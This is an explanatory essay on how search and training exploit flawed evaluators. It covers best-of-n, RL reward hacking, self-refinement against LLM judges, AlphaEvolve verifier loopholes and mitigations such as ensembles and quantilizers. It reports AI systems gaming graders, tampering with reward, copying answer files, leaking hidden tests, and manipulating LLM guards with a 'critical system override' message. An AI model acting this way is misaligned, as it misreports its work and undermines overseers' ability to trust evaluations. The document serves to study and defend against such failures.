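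Thrun and Schwartz worked out how accurate the estimates must be in a task where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Far from the goal, neighbouring states have almost the same value, so a small overestimate can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five possible actions at each, they predicted from a worst-case analysis that learning would fail once ε exceeded 0.0094. They expected a smaller effect in games, because few moves in a position are good. In their test with a simulated robot, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98. One type of network often gave values too high by 10 or more, though no policy could earn more than 1.

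*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives a cleaner example, using roulette. The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing, which earns $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A policy based on those values would never stop betting. Q-learning with a table of values provably converges to the correct values eventually, but 100,000 rounds were far too few.

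Van Hasselt's remedy was to learn two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one to choose the best-looking action and the other to estimate its value. Since the second set's errors are independent of the choice, the average in the five-action example falls from 1.16 to 0. The method can underestimate values when some actions are better than others, because it sometimes picks a worse one.

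van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested a version of this on DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep network and learns Atari games from the screen. DQN overestimated values in all 49 games. In two games where the overestimates became extreme, its scores fell as they grew. The new version, Double DQN, raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%. Some games got worse, with Centipede falling from 63% to 21%. But Double DQN changes only how the target is calculated, so this is good evidence that the overestimates had been damaging the policies. The remedy is incomplete, because the second set of estimates is an older copy of the same network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) says that it only partially mitigates the bias.

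PPO and similar methods work from the scores of responses the policy has generated, so they don't take this maximum, and the bias in Q-learning's targets doesn't carry over to them directly. A language model trained this way exploits its evaluator mainly by finding and reinforcing outputs that the evaluator overrates.

### Reward hacking learned in training

In an early example, policies trained against reward models that favoured long answers learned to write longer ones, whether or not the extra words helped.

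*Reward hacking* occurs when a model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes hacking learned in training from hacking that a model with fixed parameters works out from feedback while it answers.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to write stories using its own judgements as the reward. Its score on a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and it began inserting stray symbols, including a meaningless run of punctuation where one story needed a word or phrase. A writer would hardly ever produce flaws like these by chance, and a poor judge might not penalize them. The paper's own training method, which compares stories in pairs and uses a curriculum, brought repetition down to 7.52, so training against a learned judge doesn't always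 increase repetition.

Most of the recent measurements come from programming, where the evaluator is usually a set of tests. A model can pass by solving the problem or by exploiting the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three models in an environment that allowed such exploits, then gave them problems from HumanEval, which they had not trained on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking rose from 3% to 38%. Some of that rise came from earlier training to imitate synthetic examples, but reinforcement learning increased hacking further in all three models.

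This doesn't show that training found hacks best-of-n would have missed. If 3% of the original model's answers to every problem were hacks, 16 draws would include at least one 39% of the time. Best-of-16 would then cheat about as often as the trained policy if the grader scored hacks above honest solutions. But the trained policy cheats that often with a single draw, and on problems it wasn't trained on.

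*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models on the same tool-use tasks and finds substantially more hacking in those trained with reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in programming environments with exploitable tests. It measures hacking on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Some versions of the model first received training meant to improve their character, but this did not prevent hacking.

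However, more reinforcement learning does not necessarily lead to more hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's successive reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. Developers also fix their training environments over time, and a better model can solve more problems without hacking.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Best-of-n can't spread such exploits across prompts, because its selection on one prompt doesn't affect the candidates it generates for the next.

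In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and faulty settings, so the share of environments that rewarded cheating was smaller. Anthropic doesn't report that share. It also says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

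In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that Anthropic knew to be exploitable, to see what would happen without such checks. The model learned to cheat in training, and in simulated tests it also attacked computer systems and tampered with its own reward to get a higher score. The original model never made such attacks. The trained model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it behaved well in tests without a clear grader.

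That is close to what Turner calls a grader-optimizer, and training alone produced it, without any search over plans built around the model. The experiment used one model and environments chosen for their flaws, so it can't show how often ordinary training produces this result. But the policy pursued high scores from graders it had never encountered, which counts against the idea that a policy stops pursuing high scores once its training evaluator is gone.

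### Best-of-n with a trained policy

A developer can also train a policy with reinforcement learning and then draw many answers from it. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Best of N Worlds*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one answer passed all the tests.

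| Problem set | Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| CodeContests | After training | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Before training | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | After training | 26.8% | 49.3% |

Training improved the model's single answers but made the best of 128 answers slightly worse. The trained model still gained from more samples, but less than the original did. Bagirov and colleagues attribute this to training making the model more confident and its answers more alike. They cite Yue and colleagues, who had earlier found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

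An exaggerated example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves an easy problem in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 2%, while the trained model solves them in 90% and 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the original 26%. With 128 attempts per problem, both almost always solve the easy one, but the original solves the hard one 92% of the time and the trained model about 1%.

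None of this is overoptimization, because the same tests both selected the answer and determined whether it was correct. With a flawed evaluator, earlier training could make search worse in another way. Best-of-n can return only what its model produces, and training changes what the model produces. If training has raised the frequency of the odd string from one output in a million to one in 100, a set of 100 candidates will include it 63% of the time. If every candidate contains it, even a perfect evaluator can't choose one without it.

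To preserve variety, Bagirov and colleagues changed the training objective so that a group of answers gets the score of its best member. Each answer receives credit for the best score in every group that contains it, so the policy can gain from attempts that usually fail. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the best of 128 answers passed 71.0% of tests on average, up from 61.9% for the original model. On CodeContests, the best-of-128 result rose only from 71.0% to 71.8%, but the result for a single answer rose from 31.7% to 37.0%. This objective might be riskier with a learned evaluator, since one badly overrated answer would give its whole group a high score.

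### Policies trained to copy best-of-n

Drawing many candidates for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so some developers *distil* best-of-n by training a policy to produce in one draw the kind of answer that best-of-n would select. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, at the same KL divergence, no policy's win rate against the original model can exceed best-of-n's by more than one percentage point, which makes best-of-n attractive to copy. However, the reward model's ranking decides these wins, so the result doesn't establish how the policies compare on gold reward.

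A policy that imitated best-of-n perfectly would have the same gap between proxy and gold reward, but no study seems to have measured whether policies trained to imitate it do. Like other trained policies, they should still exploit evaluator errors that recur across prompts but stop exploiting many that are specific to one prompt. They should also lose some of best-of-n's real quality.

Distillation can also remove the limit on what best-of-n reaches. *Faster WIND* (2024) studies repeated distillation, where each round draws its candidates from the policy that the previous round produced. If ten answers are each the best of ten, the best of them is the best of 100. After six perfect rounds of best-of-10, a single draw is equivalent to best-of-1,000,000 from the original policy and would contain the odd string 63% of the time. After a seventh round, it would almost always contain it.

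Real rounds use limited data, so they can easily miss a flaw this rare. If the first round trains on 10,000 selected answers, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them contains the string, and the policy can't learn to produce it without an example. But a flaw that appears in one output in 1,000 would be in about 100 of those answers, and the next round would start from a policy that produces it about ten times as often.

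The training objective matters too. *Faster WIND* describes training a policy, with a KL penalty, to maximize its win rate against the original model instead of its average reward. An answer that the reward model overrates by 100 points then counts for no more than one that narrowly comes first. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy makes even the top-ranked output only about ten times as likely as before, so the string would go from one output in a million to one in 100,000. But if each round measures the win rate against the latest policy, the string can become ten times as common each round.

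## What happens when a language model revises its output against a score?

A language model can also exploit an evaluator without any training if it sees the scores of its earlier attempts. In *iterative refinement*, the model writes a draft, an evaluator scores it and often comments on it, and the model then writes another draft with the old one and its score in the prompt. The process is called *self-refinement* when the same model is also the evaluator.

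Best-of-n draws every candidate independently from the same distribution, π(y | x). In refinement, draft k comes from

π( y | x, y₁, s₁, …, yₖ₋₁, sₖ₋₁ )

where the y's are the earlier drafts and the s's their scores. The model's parameters stay fixed, but each new score changes the distribution of the next draft.

This lets refinement build up combinations that independent draws almost never produce. In the earlier example of ten rewarded habits of style, only one fresh draft in ten billion has all ten. Suppose each revision redraws one randomly chosen habit, with the usual one-in-ten chance of including it, and is kept only if the score rises. The draft then has all ten habits after about 280 revisions on average. A model that reads comments asking for particular habits might need only a few revisions.

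Refinement can also do worse than independent samples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) warns that refinement can anchor a model to an early hypothesis, which is a problem on puzzles where the first idea is often wrong.

### Self-refinement of essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 human-written college application essays. An author model revised each essay five times, using a judge model's comments and scores. The judge scored conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, and gave an overall score. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge in half the runs, and GPT-4 was both in the other half. Three people rated each draft by the same rubric, and no one rated more than one draft from the same run.

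With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones. In the last revision, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Pan and colleagues call this *in-context reward hacking* because it happens within the model's prompt, without changing its parameters.

In one of their GPT-3.5 examples, the essay is about a student learning to lead a choral speaking team. The first revision mostly reworded the essay. The second reworded the opening again and added two sentences that repeated the essay's lesson about leadership. The judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 8 and then to 9, although the revisions added almost no new details. The next revision left the text unchanged, and the score dropped to 7.

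The gap between the judge and the human raters depended on several conditions:

- **Shared history.** The author and judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. The gap was clear when both saw the same number, and larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap wasn't statistically significant.
- **Presence in the conversation.** A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones.
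- **The model.** The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores rose in the later drafts.
- **The criterion.** With GPT-3.5, the judge's and the human raters' scores both kept rising only for conventions.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes language-model judges as biased toward their own writing. Neither can fully explain the inflated scores, because the second judge was also the same model and its scores weren't inflated, so something in the conversation must have mattered too. For example, a judge that has just asked for more reflection may reward a draft for following its advice, whether or not the essay is better. But with only 23 essays in each condition, a small gap could easily have gone undetected.

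Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and others, in which a language model revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity. That study measured harm to a second goal that the score left out, whereas the essay experiment compared two ratings of the same goal. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) claims that reinforcement learning within the prompt can make honest models reward hack.

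### Later evidence on learned judges

The models in the essay experiment are now old, but newer systems have similar problems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model converted images of tables into HTML and revised each result over eight rounds of feedback from a judge. Quality, measured independently by comparing the results with correct versions, fell significantly on a set of 476 tables and was about the same on average on another set of 272.

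The judge gave the same score to between 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different outputs. Even among pairs that clearly differed in quality on the independent measure, it tied 23.6% to 42.2%. The decline may therefore have come from rewriting with little guidance rather than from the model exploiting the judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on systems for reviewing contracts and code, describes a clearer case of exploitation. In these systems, one language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the changes that scored well. The judge in one system favoured explanations containing certain keywords, and the optimizer made the reviewing model begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

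The size of that jump is uncertain. The suites that graded explanations have at most 19 cases each, and no single total of 19 or fewer can produce both percentages, so the two figures probably cover different sets of cases. Wahi also ran most evaluations only once.

### Evolutionary search with hand-written evaluators

A language model can refine programs in the same way. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs and repeatedly uses a language model to modify some of the best. A hand-written evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the high scorers become the starting points for later changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

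One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The largest known set had 110 points. Other researchers had suspected that 112 was possible but hadn't found such a set after months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one within days. A set of 112 points contains 227,920 triples, and a computer can check them all, so there is no evaluator error for the search to exploit.

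Many conditions can't be checked completely. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the verifier tested a condition only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at every multiple of 1/1,000. The function −sin²(1000πx) is zero at all of those points and negative everywhere else, so it passes.

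A correct score can also cover too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that worked on grids of every size, but scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but the one the researchers tested on other sizes performed inconsistently.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure, though their account is qualitative. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluator, but it controls what its programs return to the evaluator. One program defined a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". If an evaluator counts the points in a solution by checking the list's length,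 such a program can return a list of three points that reports a length of 1,000.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar trouble with AlphaEvolve, which it used to design classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. It describes unintended reward hacking, and the new designs improved test results by less than expected. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) tells developers to write an "unhackable" evaluator by hand and watch for unusual cases that a model could exploit.

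Hand-written code can cause errors even when the judge is a language model. In an early version of one of Wahi's systems, an optimizer replaced a code-quality judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the surrounding code recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken instructions as the best version.

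The labels can be wrong too. In another of Wahi's systems, a data-processing bug labeled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The reviewing model correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the evaluation counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions.

### When the score depends on a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two problems in which hand-written code computed the score but relied on answers from cheap language models. In one, AlphaEvolve had to write a program to identify hidden mathematical functions by asking a language model about them. The model had instructions never to reveal a function, but certain questions made it do so by accident, and the best programs became faster and faster at getting the answer this way. Restricting the replies to "yes" or "no" seemed to help, although the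 replies were often wrong.

The other problem was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Choosing at random would earn $70 on average.

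AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always win $110, but it earned only $83 because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Its next strategies manipulated the guards. Asking a guard to answer as if it were the truthful one earned $98, and claiming that a system error required honest answers earned $103. Finally, a message saying that a "critical system override" had suspended the guards' personalities earned the full $110.

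The code counted the money correctly, so the final score was accurate. But a guard really committed to lying would ignore the message, so the program had found a weakness in the language models rather than a better solution to the puzzle. Each attempt built on earlier ones and their scores, while the parameters of the language model that wrote the programs did not change.

### Cheating in capability tests

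AI agents that write and run code can look for loopholes in a test while they take it. Wahi reports that agents reviewing contracts found saved files containing the expected answers, copied them, and passed all 47 test cases. Without access to the files, the same system passed 68.1%.

More capable agents do this too. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one software task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

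METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
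| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which partly explains the very wide interval in the middle row. The figures don't show whether the model worked out its exploits during the tests or had learned to look for them in training. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

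### Is this search or an amortized policy?

The language model in these systems is an amortized policy on its own, but its prompt contains scores, so the whole system optimizes against the evaluator at runtime. In Amos's terms, the system is semi-amortized. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries entirely at runtime, and contrasts it with methods that adjust a model's parameters to a particular problem.

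The claim that amortized policies are safer because they don't consult the evaluator therefore doesn't cover a policy that receives the evaluator's scores. In best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of five independent drafts moves the output distribution by at most 0.81 nats. Five rounds of revision have no such limit, because each draft can make the next one far more likely to contain something the original model would almost never write.

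How long an exploit lasts depends on what the system keeps. When a model revises a single essay, anything it has discovered about the judge is lost when the conversation ends and can't be used on the next essay. Wahi's optimizer, however, produced a set of instructions. A model using them would write the keyword preamble for every new contract, even if it generated only one output and no judge scored it, much like a policy that had learned the exploit in training.

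AlphaEvolve sometimes evolves a fixed rule that turns a grid size directly into a construction. More often, Georgiev and colleagues had it evolve search algorithms, each given a time limit, such as 100 seconds, to find the best construction it could. A single call to the language model could then start a search through millions of candidates, all scored by the same evaluator.

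## How can search be kept from exploiting its evaluator?

Developers can limit the search, lower the scores they have reason to distrust, keep the selected output close to ordinary ones, or improve the evaluator. Each remedy addresses only some errors, and a system can combine several.

### Choosing how much to search

The simplest remedy is to stop at the n where gold reward peaks, but that n varies widely. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples because a quarter of the reward model's training labels were wrong. With the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained, performance peaked at 400 samples. A developer therefore has to measure the peak, which requires some gold scores.

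One batch of responses is enough to estimate the whole curve. Coste and colleagues generate N responses to a prompt, score each with the proxy and the gold model, and sort them by proxy reward. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then a weighted average of the gold scores, in which the i-th response from the bottom has weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of n in which that response has the highest proxy reward. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, the top response has a weight of 10%. At n = 1,000 the estimate for that prompt depends on a single response. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

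*HedgeTune*, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak by solving an equation:

1. Collect a set of responses with both proxy and gold rewards. The gold rewards could come from a language-model judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each proxy reward by its rank u, between 0 and 1.
3. Find the n that satisfies

   ∫ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

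   where g(u) is the gold reward at rank u.
4. Round n to a whole number.

Increasing n slightly raises expected gold reward if the integral is positive and lowers it if the integral is negative. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below. For n = 100, the cutoff is about the 99th percentile, so a slightly larger n helps if the top 1% of responses are better than the lower-ranked ones that best-of-100 also returns.

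In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, the gold reward g(u) at proxy rank u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). It rises up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13. On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, the expected gold reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.27 for best-of-100 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

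HedgeTune assumes that gold reward changes direction only once as n increases, which is plausible for many evaluators but not guaranteed. It also needs enough gold scores near the top of the ranking. A calibration set of 500 responses would probably miss the rare, top-scoring worthless outputs in the earlier example, and HedgeTune would then set n too high.

Limiting n protects against errors of any origin, because the damage shows in the gold scores whatever its cause. However, it doesn't correct the errors, so the system misses the better outputs that a larger search with a better evaluator would have found. The same n also has to serve every prompt, though the gold score may peak at very different values of n for different prompts.

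### Softening or randomizing the choice

*Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and returns response i with probability proportional to exp(λ·sᵢ), where sᵢ is its score. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three candidates score 0, 1 and 2, it returns the top one 67% of the time with λ = 1 and 99% of the time with λ = 5.

HedgeTune can also choose λ, using ranks as the scores. Raising λ helps as long as gold reward and proxy rank are positively correlated among the candidates, with each candidate weighted by how likely the system is to return it.

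To test this, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They used a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the best summaries, whose order they reversed. They measured the chance that the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. With only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n did 10% better on this measure than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 upwards.

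That comparison gives both methods the same n. A fairer test would compare soft best-of-n with best-of-n at its own peak, since HedgeTune can find that peak too. When there are many candidates and the scores are ranks, soft best-of-n with λ = 100 behaves much like best-of-100, and both return responses with an average rank of about 0.99. Soft best-of-n with 1,000 candidates would then use ten times as many candidates as best-of-100 for about the same result.

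*Best-of-Poisson* is meant to approximate the ideal KL-penalized policy without training. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many responses. The winner's rank, scaled from 0 to 1, is below x only if every response's rank is, which happens with probability x · e^(−μ(1−x)). If the reward is the response's rank, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for its average proxy reward.

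Ordinary best-of-n is already within about 0.02 nats, so the improvement is tiny. The main practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number. The close match doesn't hold for a policy trained on raw scores, because ranking discards the size of the differences between scores.

Khalaf and colleagues then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. They applied all three methods to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as the other methods and stayed almost level as n grew. With some proxies, any selection made the responses worse, so tuning could do no better than choosing at random.

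### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models score the same response, disagreement between them can show that at least one is wrong. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows how five models might score two responses.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
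|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 from every model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean favours A because one model badly overrates it, while the two cautious rules favour B.

The five models in the experiment learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-12,500, all three rules beat the average single model, by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized when labels were wrong.

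In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered significantly. With noisy labels, maximizing the mean of the five models' scores led the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed. The variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold, compared with about 20% when the training objective penalized variance.

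In an ensemble of five reward models, all five must score every candidate. Coste and colleagues found that four models usually did about as well as five, and noticeably better than three. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need fewer computing resources, such as several scoring layers on top of one shared network, or a small set of additional weights for each member. It cites one comparison in which the additional weights worked better against reward hacking than the separate scoring layers.

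The wrong labels in that experiment were random, but human raters also make systematic mistakes that every model trained on their judgements can learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models mostly on human judgements. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size.

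On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But in summarization and dialogue, two models with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, so ensembles of separately pretrained models generalized better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single models. Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute. Designs that share one network take less, but their members all have the same pretraining.

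Some reward hacking persisted even with the more varied ensembles. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained to be helpful overused a few standard answer formats. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these behaviors, so no rule for combining their scores could remove them.

Averaging several models' scores reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose quality and each model's error both have a variance of 1, with half of the error variance shared by all the models and half independent. Averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5. If everything is normally distributed, best-of-100 returns an expected quality of 1.77 with one model, 1.98 with five and 2.05 with infinitely many. A perfect evaluator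 would give 2.51.

The models in an ensemble also need a common scale. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so one model might score every response to a prompt three points lower than the others. If the ensemble uses the lowest score, it would then usually use that model's score and behave like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Even with this penalty, they found that using the lowest score worked less well than using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

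### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with only one reward model. They call their method *caution*, and it works as follows:

1. Have the language model write ordinary responses to a set of training prompts.
2. Run these through the reward model and record the activations of one internal layer.
3. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations from the text.
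4. For each new candidate, subtract λ times the predictor's squared error from the reward model's score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The predictor should be accurate on responses like those it trained on and inaccurate on strange ones, so a large error suggests that the reward model may also be unreliable. This adds two network passes per candidate, which take about as much compute as the original scoring. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels, though a developer would probably want some correct answers to choose λ.

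The table gives accuracy at n = 512 for the same model and main reward model that Yu and colleagues used when they measured the decline. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the other two test sets come from datasets it was not trained on.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
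| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement on GSM8K, but this is a relative figure that compares the combined method's peak accuracy, 82.6%, with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, the improvement is 9.6 percentage points. The combined method's accuracy still declined slightly from its peak.

On the two harder sets, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar-looking answer. This result supports using a penalty but suggests that the reward model was nearly useless on those sets.

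Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The penalty moved the badly formatted answer to the laundry problem from 1st to 996th, and Yu and colleagues think the formatting is probably why the predictor scored it as unusual. On the other problem, the penalty moved the short, correct answer from 976th to 1st.

The predictor needs to be accurate, but only up to a point. Larger predictors reproduced the activations more accurately but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unusual responses. The choice of activations matters more. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's output instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

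Caution can catch errors on responses that look unusual to the reward model, but not on ordinary-looking ones. For example, it can't catch a reward model's preference for summaries that end in "What should I do?" Caution may also reject an excellent response because few others resemble it.

### Choosing a typical response

In training, a KL penalty keeps a policy close to the original model. Jinnai and colleagues tried adding one to best-of-n, but it usually didn't help. They argue that probability is a poor guide to how unusual a single response is. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" mean the same thing, but they count as completely different outputs under KL divergence.

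Their *regularized best-of-n* rewards similarity to the other candidates instead. It returns the response with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β · (average similarity between y and the n candidates)

where r is the reward model's score. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With β = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns the most central candidate whatever its score.

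Jinnai and colleagues tested the method with up to 128 candidates and three weak reward models, whose rankings correlated with the gold model's at 0.32 to 0.40. They report that it beat ordinary best-of-n in a wide range of settings.

Yu and colleagues consider the method impractical for even moderately large n, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of n. There are 8,128 pairs among 128 candidates and about 78 million among 12,500. With cosine similarity, however, the system can scale the embeddings to equal length, average them once, and compare each candidate with that average. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to n.

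This method works best when the overrated response is unlike the other candidates, such as one containing a strange string of characters. If most candidates contain the same mistake, the central response probably does too, and the added term favours that response over a rare correct answer.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks possible outputs by the evaluator's score and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution π₀, such as a language model's usual outputs or the actions a person would take. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the top-scoring 1%, in proportion to how often π₀ produces each output.

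A quantilizer limits expected harm even if the evaluator is completely wrong. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's.

**Proof.** Let Q(y) be the probability that the quantilizer returns y. If y is in the top fraction, restricting the base distribution to that fraction divides its probability by q, so Q(y) = π₀(y)/q. If y is outside, Q(y) = 0. (An output on the boundary may be partly included, which gives it a probability in between.) Therefore Q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every y. Multiplying by c(y), which isn't negative, and adding over all outputs gives

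Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y)·c(y)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's.

For q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If one ordinary output in a million is disastrous, the quantilizer produces a disaster at most once in 10,000 outputs. If one in 100 is disastrous, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. The factor can't be smaller without further assumptions, as the earlier example shows. The evaluator there gave its highest scores to the one output in 1,000 that was worthless, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would return a worthless output 10% of the time, exactly 100 times as often as the base distribution.

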